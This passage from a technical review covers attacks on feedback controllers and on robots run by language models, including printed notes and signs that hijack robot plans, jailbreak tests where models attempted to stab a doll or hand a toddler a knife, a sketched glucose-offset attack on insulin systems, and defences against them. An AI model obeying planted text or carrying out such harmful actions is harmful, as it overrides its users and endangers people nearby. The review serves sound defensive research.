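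The uncompromised sensors gave less protection than the linear theory might suggest. With 10% of sensors compromised, the attack evaded the learned detectors 82% of the time, compared with 78% when the attacker controlled every sensor. A real detector has to tolerate some disagreement between meters, so an attacker can evade it by keeping the disagreement within that tolerance.

*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) examined three learned attacks that replace all the readings with generated ones. The generated readings fit the grid model better than real ones do, because a generator trained to minimise its average squared error learns the predictable part of the data and smooths away the meters' random noise. On a simulated 118-bus grid, the median of the standard residual score was 355 for normal data and between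 8 and 16 for attacked data.

The usual test raises an alarm only when the residual is too large, and it detected at most 5% of these attacks. Liu and colleagues added an alarm for residuals that are too small. This two-sided test detected 89% to 99% of the attacks and raised false alarms in about 4% of normal cases. Its detection rate fell to between 70% and 88% when the meters' noise did not follow a bell curve or was correlated between meters.

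Liu and colleagues do not cover attackers who adapt to the new test. An attacker who added the missing noise back might evade it. The test might also miss the attack by Islam and colleagues, which alters real readings instead of replacing them and so probably keeps much of their noise.

### Learned controllers in buildings and robots

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a reward. In most studies of attacks on these controllers, the main question is how much harm a small change in the input can do, and detection is secondary.

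*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) is an early example from the energy sector. It describes attacks on a controller that decided when to charge and discharge a building's battery, in a simulation built on real measurements from California. In normal operation, the controller cut electricity consumption to 88% of its level without a controller. One group of attacks changed about 99% of the controller's decisions but raised consumption to just 91–93% of that level, because most of the new decisions were nearly as good as the old ones. The strongest attack raised consumption to 327%, but it altered temperature readings by several degrees every hour, which anyone checking the readings would notice.

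A stealthier version changed each input by at most 3% of its range and raised consumption by nearly 10%. The false readings as a set passed a statistical comparison with the genuine ones, but their hour-to-hour changes did not. The control-theory attack avoids this kind of inconsistency by following the plant's equation.

Broda-Milian and colleagues also found that a controller limited to 20 fixed charging levels was much harder to disturb than one that could choose any level. The stealthiest attacks raised its consumption by about 3%. All these results concern a single building, and the simulation did not include the wider grid.

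"Safe" reinforcement learning adds a limit on unsafe behaviour to the training objective. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether controllers trained this way stay safe when someone alters their inputs (*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*). Their attacker had no access to the controller's internals and used 20 recordings of it behaving safely and practice in a similar environment. On one simulated driving task, the attack raised the average number of unsafe steps in a 300-step run from 0.1 to 257. It did more harm than random changes of the same size in 12 of 15 combinations of task and attack strength.

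On another driving task, the controller's reward barely changed while the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 12. An operator who monitored only how well the car did its job would have missed the speeding.

Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 runs with random changes and none of 20 without an attack. The attacker altered the numbers that the robot's software extracted from the camera image, along with the robot's measured speed and turning rate. This requires access to the robot's software, so the results provide little evidence about what someone could do with a poster or a projector.

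Safety training does not prevent such attacks, because the controller learns to act safely on true observations. Extra training against attacks gave mixed results. On one car task, one method cut the average number of unsafe steps under attack from 97 to 0.8, while three others left it between 65 and 72. On a drone task, those three made the controller more vulnerable.

### Glucose readings and insulin doses

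An automated insulin system is also a feedback loop. It measures the patient's glucose, calculates a dose, and measures again after the insulin has acted. As in Hallajiyan and colleagues' example, an attacker could alter a reading anywhere between the meter and the dosing model.

As a simplified example, suppose the system aims for 110 mg/dL and an attacker adds 50 to every reading. The system gives insulin until the reported level is 110, when the true level is 60, below the usual threshold of 70 for low blood sugar. In a person who makes no insulin, glucose does not return to normal by itself, so *a* is close to 1 and a constant offset nearly fits the patient's own dynamics. If the offset grew by 1 mg/dL with each reading, no single step would stand out from ordinary sensor error, and with readings every five minutes it would reach 50 in a little over four hours.

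Meals make detection harder because an unannounced snack can raise glucose quickly, so a detector has to treat such changes as normal. A finger-prick test on a separate meter would reveal the offset immediately. The calculation leaves out the delay before insulin acts and any cap on the dose. It shows how an attack could work but does not estimate how often one would succeed against a real device.

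### How well the defender must know the plant

Khazraei and colleagues' theory assumes that the attacker knows the plant's equations exactly. An attacker who has to learn them by observation will make errors, and those errors appear in the residual. Suppose the true value of *a* is 1.10 but the attacker believes it is 1.08. Each report then differs from the prediction by 0.02·*s*(*t*). The difference is 0.2 mm when the offset is 1 cm, and it grows to 2 cm when the offset reaches 1 m, after 60 steps. A defender who is equally uncertain about *a* cannot tell whether the mismatch comes from an attack.

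Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for a controller that has no explicit model of its plant. The attacker first watches the system and then intercepts its signals, sending the controller simulated readings while steering the real plant elsewhere. The detector checks whether the rewards and situations that follow each action match the long-run rewards the controller has learned to expect. It can guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough data, only if

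Φ > 2(1 + γ)·ε.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the controller gives to future rewards. Φ is the smallest mismatch in expected reward that the attacker's modelling errors cause in any situation, and ε is an upper bound on the defender's error. The defender has to know the system better than the attacker does.

Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the learning time the defender needs grows in proportion to the time the attacker spends watching. No detection method can improve on that proportionality, and the multiplier can be large. For their detector, it scales with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their experiment, and 3,610 for γ = 0.9. Attacking intermittently also helps the attacker. If the attack is active half the time, the defender's error has to be half as large, which typically takes four times as much data.

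The experiment simulated a random walk over 11 positions, a system far simpler than a car or a power grid. It confirmed that plotting the defender's learning time against the attacker's gives a nearly straight boundary between successful and failed detection. But the guarantee applies only as the observation period becomes very long, and it does not limit how long detection can take. The simulated pendulum falls in about two seconds, so a detector could meet the condition and still raise the alarm too late.

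Operators have an advantage over an intruder because they can study their plant for years before the intruder arrives. They lose much of that advantage if the intruder can copy their historical logs.

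## Jailbreaks and planted instructions in robots run by language models

An attacker has to falsify a feedback controller's measurements to mislead it without raising an alarm, and usually has to break into the system first. A robot run by a language model has a further weakness. Because the model processes text, the robot may follow a written order that someone leaves in front of its camera.

### Where the language model sits in the loop

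Many robots use a language model as a planner. The model receives camera images and a command in everyday language, and returns a plan or a series of function calls that conventional software turns into movement. The general-purpose model that drove a real car around a short course in September 2026 worked this way. In the robot-arm tests described in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, the models also looked at camera images and set the arms' positions through function calls. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose.

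This kind of planning is slow. On one task in the arm tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a median of 15 calls over a median of 107 seconds, or about one every seven seconds. Between calls, the arm acts on the model's last reading of the scene, so a planted instruction that works once can direct several seconds of movement. The planner also lacks the stream of frames that lets a car's tracker discard a single wrong reading.

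A vision-language-action model replaces the written plan with a single network that outputs movements. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, describe its inputs as an image, the robot's own state and an instruction. Leaving out the robot's state, the model computes at each step *t*

*a*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *l*),

where *x*ₜ is the current camera image, *l* is the instruction and *a*ₜ is a small movement of the arm. As with an end-to-end driving network, there is no readable statement between image and movement for an engineer to check.

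### Why words in view can act as an order

A model that reads images and text together handles both in the same form. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write its output as

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*)).

Here *p* is the operator's text and *I* is the camera image. The functions *f*ₜ and *f*ᵥ convert them into vectors in a shared space, and the language model *f*ₗ generates its answer from the combined set. The model therefore receives the operator's command and the words on a poster in the same input, and must infer from context which to follow. An ordinary stop-sign detector does not have this problem, because it can only output boxes and labels.

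Making the model ignore all text in view is not a general solution, because a robot sometimes should follow what it reads. A delivery robot, for example, may need to follow a sign that sends visitors to another entrance. *AuthGuard-R*, a 2026 paper on robot hijacking, lists transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from other agents as routes for planted instructions besides cameras.

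Which defences work depends partly on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, while in environmental prompt injection the user is honest and a third party plants the text. An adversarial patch contains no instruction, but it makes the robot's arm move wrongly while carrying out the user's request. A check on the user's request might catch a jailbreak, but it would approve an honest request even if a planted note or a patch later subverts it. Software that blanks out text in the image can stop the note but not the patch.

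*AuthGuard-R* (2026) reviews early jailbreak studies, which found that malicious requests could get robots run by language models to perform dangerous actions. Some of these requests were written by an automated search, and some were phrased to sound harmless.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested planted signs on models that chose an emergency landing place for a drone, drove a car, identified a target from the air, and steered a small real vehicle. They assume an attacker who cannot inspect the model's internals or access the robot's software, but who knows the task and the model's standing instructions and can query the model beforehand. The attack searches for a sign that works across many images of a scene, since the attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the robot will take.

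The search covers both the sign's wording and its appearance. In one driving example with pedestrians crossing ahead, the model correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to continue. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but not its word, the model chose to drive on. A test in which a robot ignores a few handmade signs therefore reveals little about what a determined attacker could do.

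The attack's highest success rates were 95.5% in aerial tracking, 81.8% in driving and 72.8% in drone landing. On the real vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%. Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Burbano and colleagues define the attack's target as a particular model output, so the driving figure counts wrong decisions, not collisions.

These results are also old for this field. The driving examples used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, while the arm tests from September 2026 used GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The CHAI percentages are good evidence that the attack is possible, but anyone assessing a robot with a newer model should measure the attack's success rate again.

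### Printed notes in front of a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested simpler notes, without searching for the best wording or colours. They placed plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets in a robot arm's workspace. Each model received an overhead photograph and a command to put fruit in the blue basket, and wrote a plan. Every photograph showed a note below the baskets. Of the 21 notes used, 20 were written to change the plan and one was a harmless greeting. They tested three models on every combination of layout (three), command wording (three) and note, ten times each, for a total of 5,670 trials.

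The table shows how often each model's plan did what the note called for. The rows for different kinds of note show averages over the three versions of the command.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Notes that look like ordinary labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notes that state a new sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Notes that contradict the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
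| Notes that claim to come from an authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| All notes, with a warning in the model's instructions | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| All notes, with a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| All notes, with text in the image blanked out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The note with a greeting never produced the outcome an attacker wanted, so the paper alone does not explain the results. Claimed authority made the largest difference. Notes written to look like a message from the operator, the system or a safety procedure redirected the two commercial models in about seven in ten trials.

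The averages in the first row understate the risk because an attacker would choose the best note instead of a random one. One note, written to look like an operator's order, succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. Even if it always worked on GPT-4o and Gemini, that average means it worked at least 40% of the time on Qwen, eight times Qwen's overall rate. The 1,800 attack trials per model are also closer to 180 different tests, because the ten repeats of each test used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time.

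More detailed commands did not make the robot safer. On Gemini, the attack succeeded 41.2% of the time when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule and 21.3% of the time when the command only named the basket. Notes with a new rule worked only when the command already contained a rule to replace.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the note's instruction and followed it over the user's, so better vision would not have prevented these failures.

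Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and report that it complied whenever its explanation mentioned the note, but their other figures contradict the second claim. Qwen followed the note in 90 trials and explicitly rejected it in 20.2% of the 1,710 failed attacks, or about 345 trials. It therefore complied in only about a fifth of the trials in which it mentioned the note, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Inattention may still explain most of Qwen's resistance, since it did not mention the note in most trials, but a short explanation is an unreliable guide to what the model used to reach its answer.

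The defences in the last three rows did well in these tests, but Samarakoon and colleagues did not try them against notes designed to defeat them. Blanking out text would also leave a robot unable to do its job if it has to read medicine labels or warehouse shelves. Every successful attack produced a wrong plan for sorting plastic fruit, and the arm never moved, so the study did not test whether a note that takes over the plan can make a robot hurt someone.

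### A refusal depends on seeing the danger

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests may not stop a robot it controls from following an attacker's orders. A chatbot can treat some requests as dangerous in any setting. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* points out that a robot has to judge from context whether an action that is reasonable in one situation is unsafe in another. For example, an instruction to cut the object on the table can be harmless or dangerous depending on the object, and the robot relies on its cameras to tell the difference.

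Robocurve, a US company that tests robot safety, examined this dependence in an experiment called RoboSpoof, published in November 2026. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes the set-up. Two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google each controlled a pair of robot arms and received images from three low-resolution cameras. The researchers asked each model to perform five dangerous actions, including stabbing a baby doll and pouring water into a toaster. They gave each model each task 12 times with unaltered images, 12 times with blurred images and 12 times with images edited to hide the hazard, making 900 trials in all. In the edited images, an apple replaced the doll and a cooking pot replaced the toaster.

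ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that the models attempted the dangerous action in 81 of 300 trials with true images (27%), 263 with blurred images (88%) and 291 with edited ones (97%). Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, adds that even the most cautious of the five models was not fully protected.

The 97% is the least surprising of these figures. When the video shows an apple, agreeing to stab it is a reasonable response, and safety training that made the model refuse would also stop it from preparing fruit. The defence has to lie outside safety training, for example in protecting the video or comparing it with another sensor.

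When the images were blurred, the models went ahead with dangerous actions even though they could not see clearly what they were acting on. This suggests a failure of judgement, because blurring hides the doll without putting an apple in its place. A more cautious planner would stop or look again before using a knife. Blurring is also much easier to cause than a convincing edit. A smear on the lens is enough, and that could happen by accident, whereas editing the video requires access to the robot's cameras, software or network.

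The researchers supplied both the dangerous request and the false image, so RoboSpoof combines a malicious user with falsified perception. An intruder who controls the video might not need a malicious user, because an honest request to slice food becomes dangerous if the image shows food where there is something else. RoboSpoof did not test honest requests, but its results give little reason to expect that the model would detect the substitution.

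The models tried to carry out the undisguised request in 27% of trials, even though the cameras showed the true scene. Undisguised requests produced much worse results in RoboHarm, an earlier Robocurve test. Tom's Hardware reports that in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted four dangerous tasks, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster, in 158 of 160 trials. On a fifth task, stabbing a doll, Fable refused all 20 times and Astra never refused.

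The two tests used different tasks and partly different models, so the lower figure in November does not show that robots had become safer since September. Arab48 also mentions instructions that forbid harmful tasks, which may have contributed to the difference if the September models had none. In either case, an attacker who can give such a robot orders may not need a jailbreak or a false image.

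Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar gap between how models answer questions and how they act when controlling a robot. They tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then in a simulation where the model controlled a robot. The models almost always gave safe answers to the written questions. As a robot controller, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. But a model's record of refusing dangerous requests in chat is weak evidence that a robot using the same model will act safely.

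Robots often fail to complete the dangerous tasks they attempt. In RoboHarm, Fable completed 34 of the 80 dangerous tasks it attempted, and Astra completed 60 of 97. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model in the same test, completed only 6 of 71. Robocurve attributes MolmoAct2's low rate to lack of skill, not caution. A robot that is harmless only because it is clumsy will become more dangerous as its skills improve, unless its judgement improves too.

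### Patches that disturb movement directly

A patch can disrupt a vision-language-action model without containing a persuasive message. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (June 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open model that many attack studies use. With the patch standing in the workspace, the arm's success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 36 of 50 trials (72%) to 6 of 50 (12%). Its success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 29 of 50 (58%) to 4 of 50 (8%).

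The patch changes which part of the image the network associates with a noun in the instruction, such as "bottle", and pushes the arm towards sharply curved movements. In simulation, the arm's first movement after the patch appeared was mostly 30° to 60° away from its normal direction. At 45°, an arm that travels 10 cm ends up about 7 cm to one side of its intended path, so its next movement starts from the wrong place.

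Feedback still helped in some cases. The attack was less effective on tasks with short, tightly constrained movements, where small deviations had less chance to build up. Two simple countermeasures, compressing and blurring the image, barely reduced the attack's success.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has, besides a printer, some information from inside the model and a recording of the first part of the robot's movement, but not the rest. Another 2026 attack, by Han and colleagues, requires less information from inside the model and makes patches that resemble ordinary pictures. In one version, the attacker only needs to be able to submit images and instructions to the model and see the movements it returns. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 86% of its tasks on average with these patches in view.

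The same model failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in place of the patch. About 46 percentage points of the 86% failure rate are therefore due to the adversarial content, and 16 to the presence of an unfamiliar object. Wang and colleagues did not test a harmless picture on the real arm, so some of the drop they measured may also be due to an unfamiliar object, although a 16-point effect could not account for a fall of 50 or 60.

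CertVLA defends against patches by strengthening the model, an approach covered in the next section. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) instead compares the arm's position in the image with the readings from the arm's position sensors.

### Failing a task and doing harm

Most results for patches count failed tasks, whether or not the failure does damage. An arm that leaves the bottle on the table counts the same as one that sweeps it onto the floor. Han and colleagues try to make the robot perform specific movements chosen by the attacker, but their simulation score also appears to count any failed task as a successful attack, since it is above zero even without a patch. A high score on such a measure shows that an attacker can stop the robot from doing its task, which can be serious if the task is landing a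 drone or delivering medicine. It does not show that the attacker can direct the robot into a person.

A robot can also cause harm while doing exactly what the user asked. In November, *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) showed this without using false images, planted text or patches. The attacker only rearranges objects already in the room. For example, if a user asks the robot to clear a desk, the attacker might place a heavy object on top of the item to be removed, so that it falls when the robot correctly picks up that item.

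Liu and colleagues built 143 scenario templates, each with three layouts: a safe one, one containing the trap, and a control with the same objects moved by a similar amount but no hazard, such as the heavy object standing beside the item. They tested seven systems in simulation, including four vision-language-action models. In the trap layouts, 78.6% to 92.9% of runs ended in a hazardous outcome, compared with 0% to 1.4% in the controls, so an unusual-looking scene was not enough to cause the failures.

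All seven systems identified the right object every time. In more than 90% of pairs, they made the same first eight movements in the safe and trap layouts. People shown a sample of 30 scenes told the dangerous layouts from the safe ones with about 96% accuracy, which rules out the possibility that the cameras could not show the hazard.

Liu and colleagues kept a trap only if the robot's normal action set it off, so a robot that ignores the layout should cause a hazard about as often as it normally completes the task. The average hazard rate in trap scenes was 83.6%, close to the average success rate of 85.9% in safe scenes. The system called π₀ had the highest success rate in safe scenes (95.7%), so a test of task success alone would have ranked it best, but it also caused the most hazards in trap scenes (92.9%). These scenes were built to be dangerous, so the rates do not estimate how often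 an ordinary untidy room would cause an accident.

The vulnerability persisted when Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π₀ on physical robots, with 60 trials of each model in each kind of layout. In the terms of the earlier hazard analysis, the robot's beliefs about which objects are present can all be true, but it lacks a belief about what will happen when it moves one of them. Cross-checking sensors would not help, because their readings would all agree.

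Checking proposed actions can help. RoboGuard and similar systems check a planner's output against safety rules. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the physical consequences of each movement and block hazardous ones. In simulation, this model cut hazardous outcomes to between 4.3% and 10% for the five systems they tested, but it also lowered those systems' completion rates on safe tasks by about 4 to 9 percentage points.

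## Making the model itself harder to fool

A filter that blocks dangerous movements does not make the model itself harder to fool. Defenders can also train the model on attacks, clean its input, or run it on many altered copies of the input and combine the answers. The last method can give certified robustness, a proof that no input change of a stated kind and size can alter the output.

### Training on attacks

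Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The defender looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

the average, over training pairs (*x*, *y*), of the maximum, over all changes *d* no larger than ε, of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *d*), *y*),

where *L* is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the correct answer. Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, a search finds changes that raise the penalty as far as possible. The training step then adjusts θ to lower the penalty on those altered images. The search starts again with the next batch, because the old changes no longer work as well on the new parameters.

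If the search takes ten steps, and each needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The finished model runs as fast as one trained the ordinary way. Vassilev and colleagues note in their taxonomy for NIST (2025) that the method usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the kinds of manipulation included in the training. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a small YOLO detector trained on stop signs with adversarial patches. The training cut one stop-sign patch's success rate from 73% to 19%. The success rate of a rectangular patch on a person barely changed, from 69% to 68%, and a square one worked slightly more often than before. Protection partly carried over to cars, where one patch's success rate fell from 87% to 50%. The detector's average precision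 on ordinary images fell from 0.562 to 0.539.

Training a model on one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a stop-sign detector on a sticker-style attack. On images altered by Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method, the retrained detector's average precision was 0.41, compared with 0.73 for the original.

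The same team retrained the model that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. For vehicles within 20 m, training on a mixture of four attacks cut the average error under the strongest attack from 34 m to 6 m. Chen and colleagues warn that this training damages long-range estimates, because the retrained model placed vehicles 60 to 80 m away an average of 43 m too close. That figure comes from one test with random noise. The average error was below 1.5 m in the other three tests at that range, so the experiment needs to be repeated to confirm the warning.

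Lyu and colleagues retrained their overhead-map models on 500 examples of their own vehicle camouflage. One model's detection score under attack rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost matching its score of 0.618 without an attack. Such a recovery is convincing only if it also holds against new camouflage designed to fool the retrained model.

### Cleaning the input, and how attackers get round it

Input cleaning tries to remove the attack before the image reaches the model. It may compress or blur the image, or look for suspicious patches and paint over them. If *g* is the cleaning step and *f* is the model, the system computes *f*(*g*(*x*)) for an image *x*. An attacker who knows this searches for a change *d* that makes *f*(*g*(*x* + *d*)) wrong. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

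Many input cleaners looked strong at first because they disrupted the attacker's search without removing the weakness. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel often has no effect, and a search that relies on slopes gets no guidance. Attackers get round this by treating the rounding as a smooth function while they search. If the cleaner is random, they average over many random draws. NIST's taxonomy cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences.

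*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which JPEG compression cut the success rate of an attack on a vision-language model from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% once the attackers took the compression into account.

Diffusion purifiers are a more powerful kind of cleaner. They add noise to the image, then use an image-generating model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attack too. *ADBM* (2024) describes earlier adaptive tests of one such purifier, DiffPure, as insufficient, partly because calculating a slope through dozens of cleaning steps takes so much memory. In *TARO* (2026), an attack designed for diffusion purifiers reduced the accuracy of two of them to 0.0% on small images. A new purifier proposed in the same paper did better, though in a test on only 64 images.

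Purifiers may still help against attackers who do not know about them. Lin and colleagues tested this with models that choose a product on a rendered web page. One purifier kept accuracy under attack at 85%. Among simpler cleaners that affected normal accuracy no more than the purifier did, none kept accuracy under attack above 40%. But shrinking images to the purifier's usual size lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on questions about text in photographs, and a robot that reads labels would have the same problem.

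Slow processing is another obstacle in a control loop. The diffusion cleaner that Chen and colleagues tested took one to two seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 m in that time.

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, uses randomness differently, generating up to ten variants of the detector for each frame and giving each variant its own scrambling of the pixels. It needs no adversarial examples in training. AdROD cut the success rate of the stop-sign patch from 73% on the plain detector to 20%, and that of the rectangular patch on a person from 69% to 17%. It does not address appearing attacks.

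The adaptive tests of AdROD may understate how often it can be fooled. Attackers who knew everything except the random numbers succeeded at most 26% of the time. But in one test, attackers with full knowledge of the components succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 20% for a patch made without knowledge of the defence. Extra knowledge cannot weaken an attacker, who could always use the old patch, so the search must have missed the best attack. A better search might exceed 26%. Lin and colleagues similarly check that accuracy does not rise when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes.

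### Voting over noisy copies

Adaptive attacks broke so many defences that researchers looked for some that no future attack could break. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winning answer has a probability *p*A and the runner-up has *p*B. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the standard result. The winner stays the same under any change to the input whose Euclidean length is less than

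*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a bell curve's area that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote cannot change much. At worst, a change of length *r* reduces the winner's probability from Φ(*z*) to Φ(*z* − *r*/σ).

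If σ = 0.25, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, with pixel values between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so *R* = 0.125 × 4.65 = 0.58. A change of that length could bring the winning class's probability down to 50%.

A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, each of which can change by up to 1. The total change can therefore have a length of up to √7,500, or about 87, which is 150 times *R*. Even turning one black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.7, which falls outside the guarantee. Extending the guarantee to any change in the patch, with the same vote, would require σ of about 37, and noise that strong would hide everything in the picture.

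The guarantee is also weak against faint changes spread across large images. A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over a 640 by 640 colour image, alters each value by about an eighth of a brightness step. The guarantee is more useful for a controller that reads ten sensor values on the same 0-to-1 scale, because it still holds if all ten are wrong by 0.18 at once.

The defender can only estimate the probabilities by running the classifier many times, and Voráček notes that 100,000 runs per input is usual. Wu and colleagues' plain detector processes 67 images per second on an embedded computer, so 100,000 runs would take 25 minutes. Doing only 100 runs would still take 1.5 s, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to cover its whole stopping distance. It would also reduce *R* to about 0.37 at the usual 99.9% confidence, even if all the runs agreed. To save time, a defender can use Voráček's improved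 method, which stops sampling as soon as the answer is clear, and can spread the runs over several processors.

Averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of its input works better for labels than for movements. If half the copies lead a drone to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average may steer it straight into the obstacle. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), a smoothed drone controller crashed in 41 simulated flights, while a version that first grouped similar manoeuvres crashed in 10.

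### Masking out a patch

A patch certificate applies to changes of any strength, as long as they stay within an area of limited size. The defender covers different parts of the image in turn, using enough masks that at least one must hide the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image classifier, the defender can then compare the answers for the masked images. If they all agree, the patch did not determine the answer, because at least one of them was produced with the patch hidden.

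A robot's movements are continuous, so two masked images rarely produce exactly the same output. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the masking method to vision-language-action models.

1. Cover part of the image with one mask and compute a movement.
2. Keep that mask, add each of the other masks in turn, and compute a movement each time.
3. Accept the first movement if all the others are close enough to it. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

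One of the second masks must have covered the patch, so any movement the defence accepts is close to one that the patch could not influence. This is true whatever pattern is on the patch, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. By the same logic, it should also be true of a written note small enough to fit under a mask.

"Close enough" is measured relative to how much masking normally changes the robot's movements, not as a distance in centimetres, so the certificate does not by itself keep the arm away from a person. The certificate also covers only one connected area of limited size in each camera image. A patch within that limit when seen from far away may exceed it as a wrist camera approaches.

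Lu and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household handling tasks, with patches in view. The defended OpenVLA-OFT model completed an average of 94% of runs across the four task groups, and every decision in those runs was certified. The π₀ model completed 83.5%, but only 61.75% of its runs were both successful and fully certified. Some models did worse when object textures were altered, with OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falling to 78%.

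A real robot arm attempted a pick-and-place task ten times in each condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes had a full certificate. The difference between four and six out of ten could easily be chance.

The defence needs a lot of computing. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, a single decision takes between 66 and 4,161 runs of the model. If each run took 50 ms and none ran in parallel, that would be between 3.3 seconds and 3.5 minutes. A missing certificate is also weak evidence of an attack, because Lu and colleagues calibrated the defence so that up to half of unattacked runs may lack a full certificate. When no movement passes, their robot carries out the best candidate anyway, although a cautious designer could make it stop.

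### From one frame to a whole journey

CertVLA certifies a run only if every decision in it passes. Certification alone does not prove that the robot completes its task. For that, Lu and colleagues' theorem also requires that any run whose movements all stay within the tolerance ends in success, which must be shown separately for each task.

Certifying every step becomes harder as runs get longer. If 99% of frames qualify for a certificate, independently of each other, all 200 frames in a ten-second drive qualify only 13% of the time. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids this problem by certifying the total reward for the whole run, so individual actions may change as long as the total stays high enough.

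Their proof had to deal with an attacker who watches the run and adapts. The ordinary smoothing proof assumes that the attack shifts the cloud of noisy inputs without changing its shape. In a control loop, the attacker can choose the next change after seeing how the system responded to earlier noise, which distorts the cloud. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker still does no better, in the worst case, than one who makes a single change at the first step. If a run normally meets its target with probability *p*, then under attack it does so with probability at least

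Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ),

where *B* is the combined length of all the changes during the run. With *p* = 0.99 and both *B* and σ equal to 0.25, the guaranteed minimum is 91%. The target could be "no collision" instead of a reward.

A single budget covers all the attacker's changes over the whole run. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives the budget used by a change of length ε at each of *H* steps as *B* = ε√*H*. Over 200 frames, a budget of 0.58 allows only 0.04 per frame. A poster that stays in view for ten seconds would exceed that limit immediately. A per-frame guarantee can therefore be extended to a whole trajectory, but only against much smaller changes.

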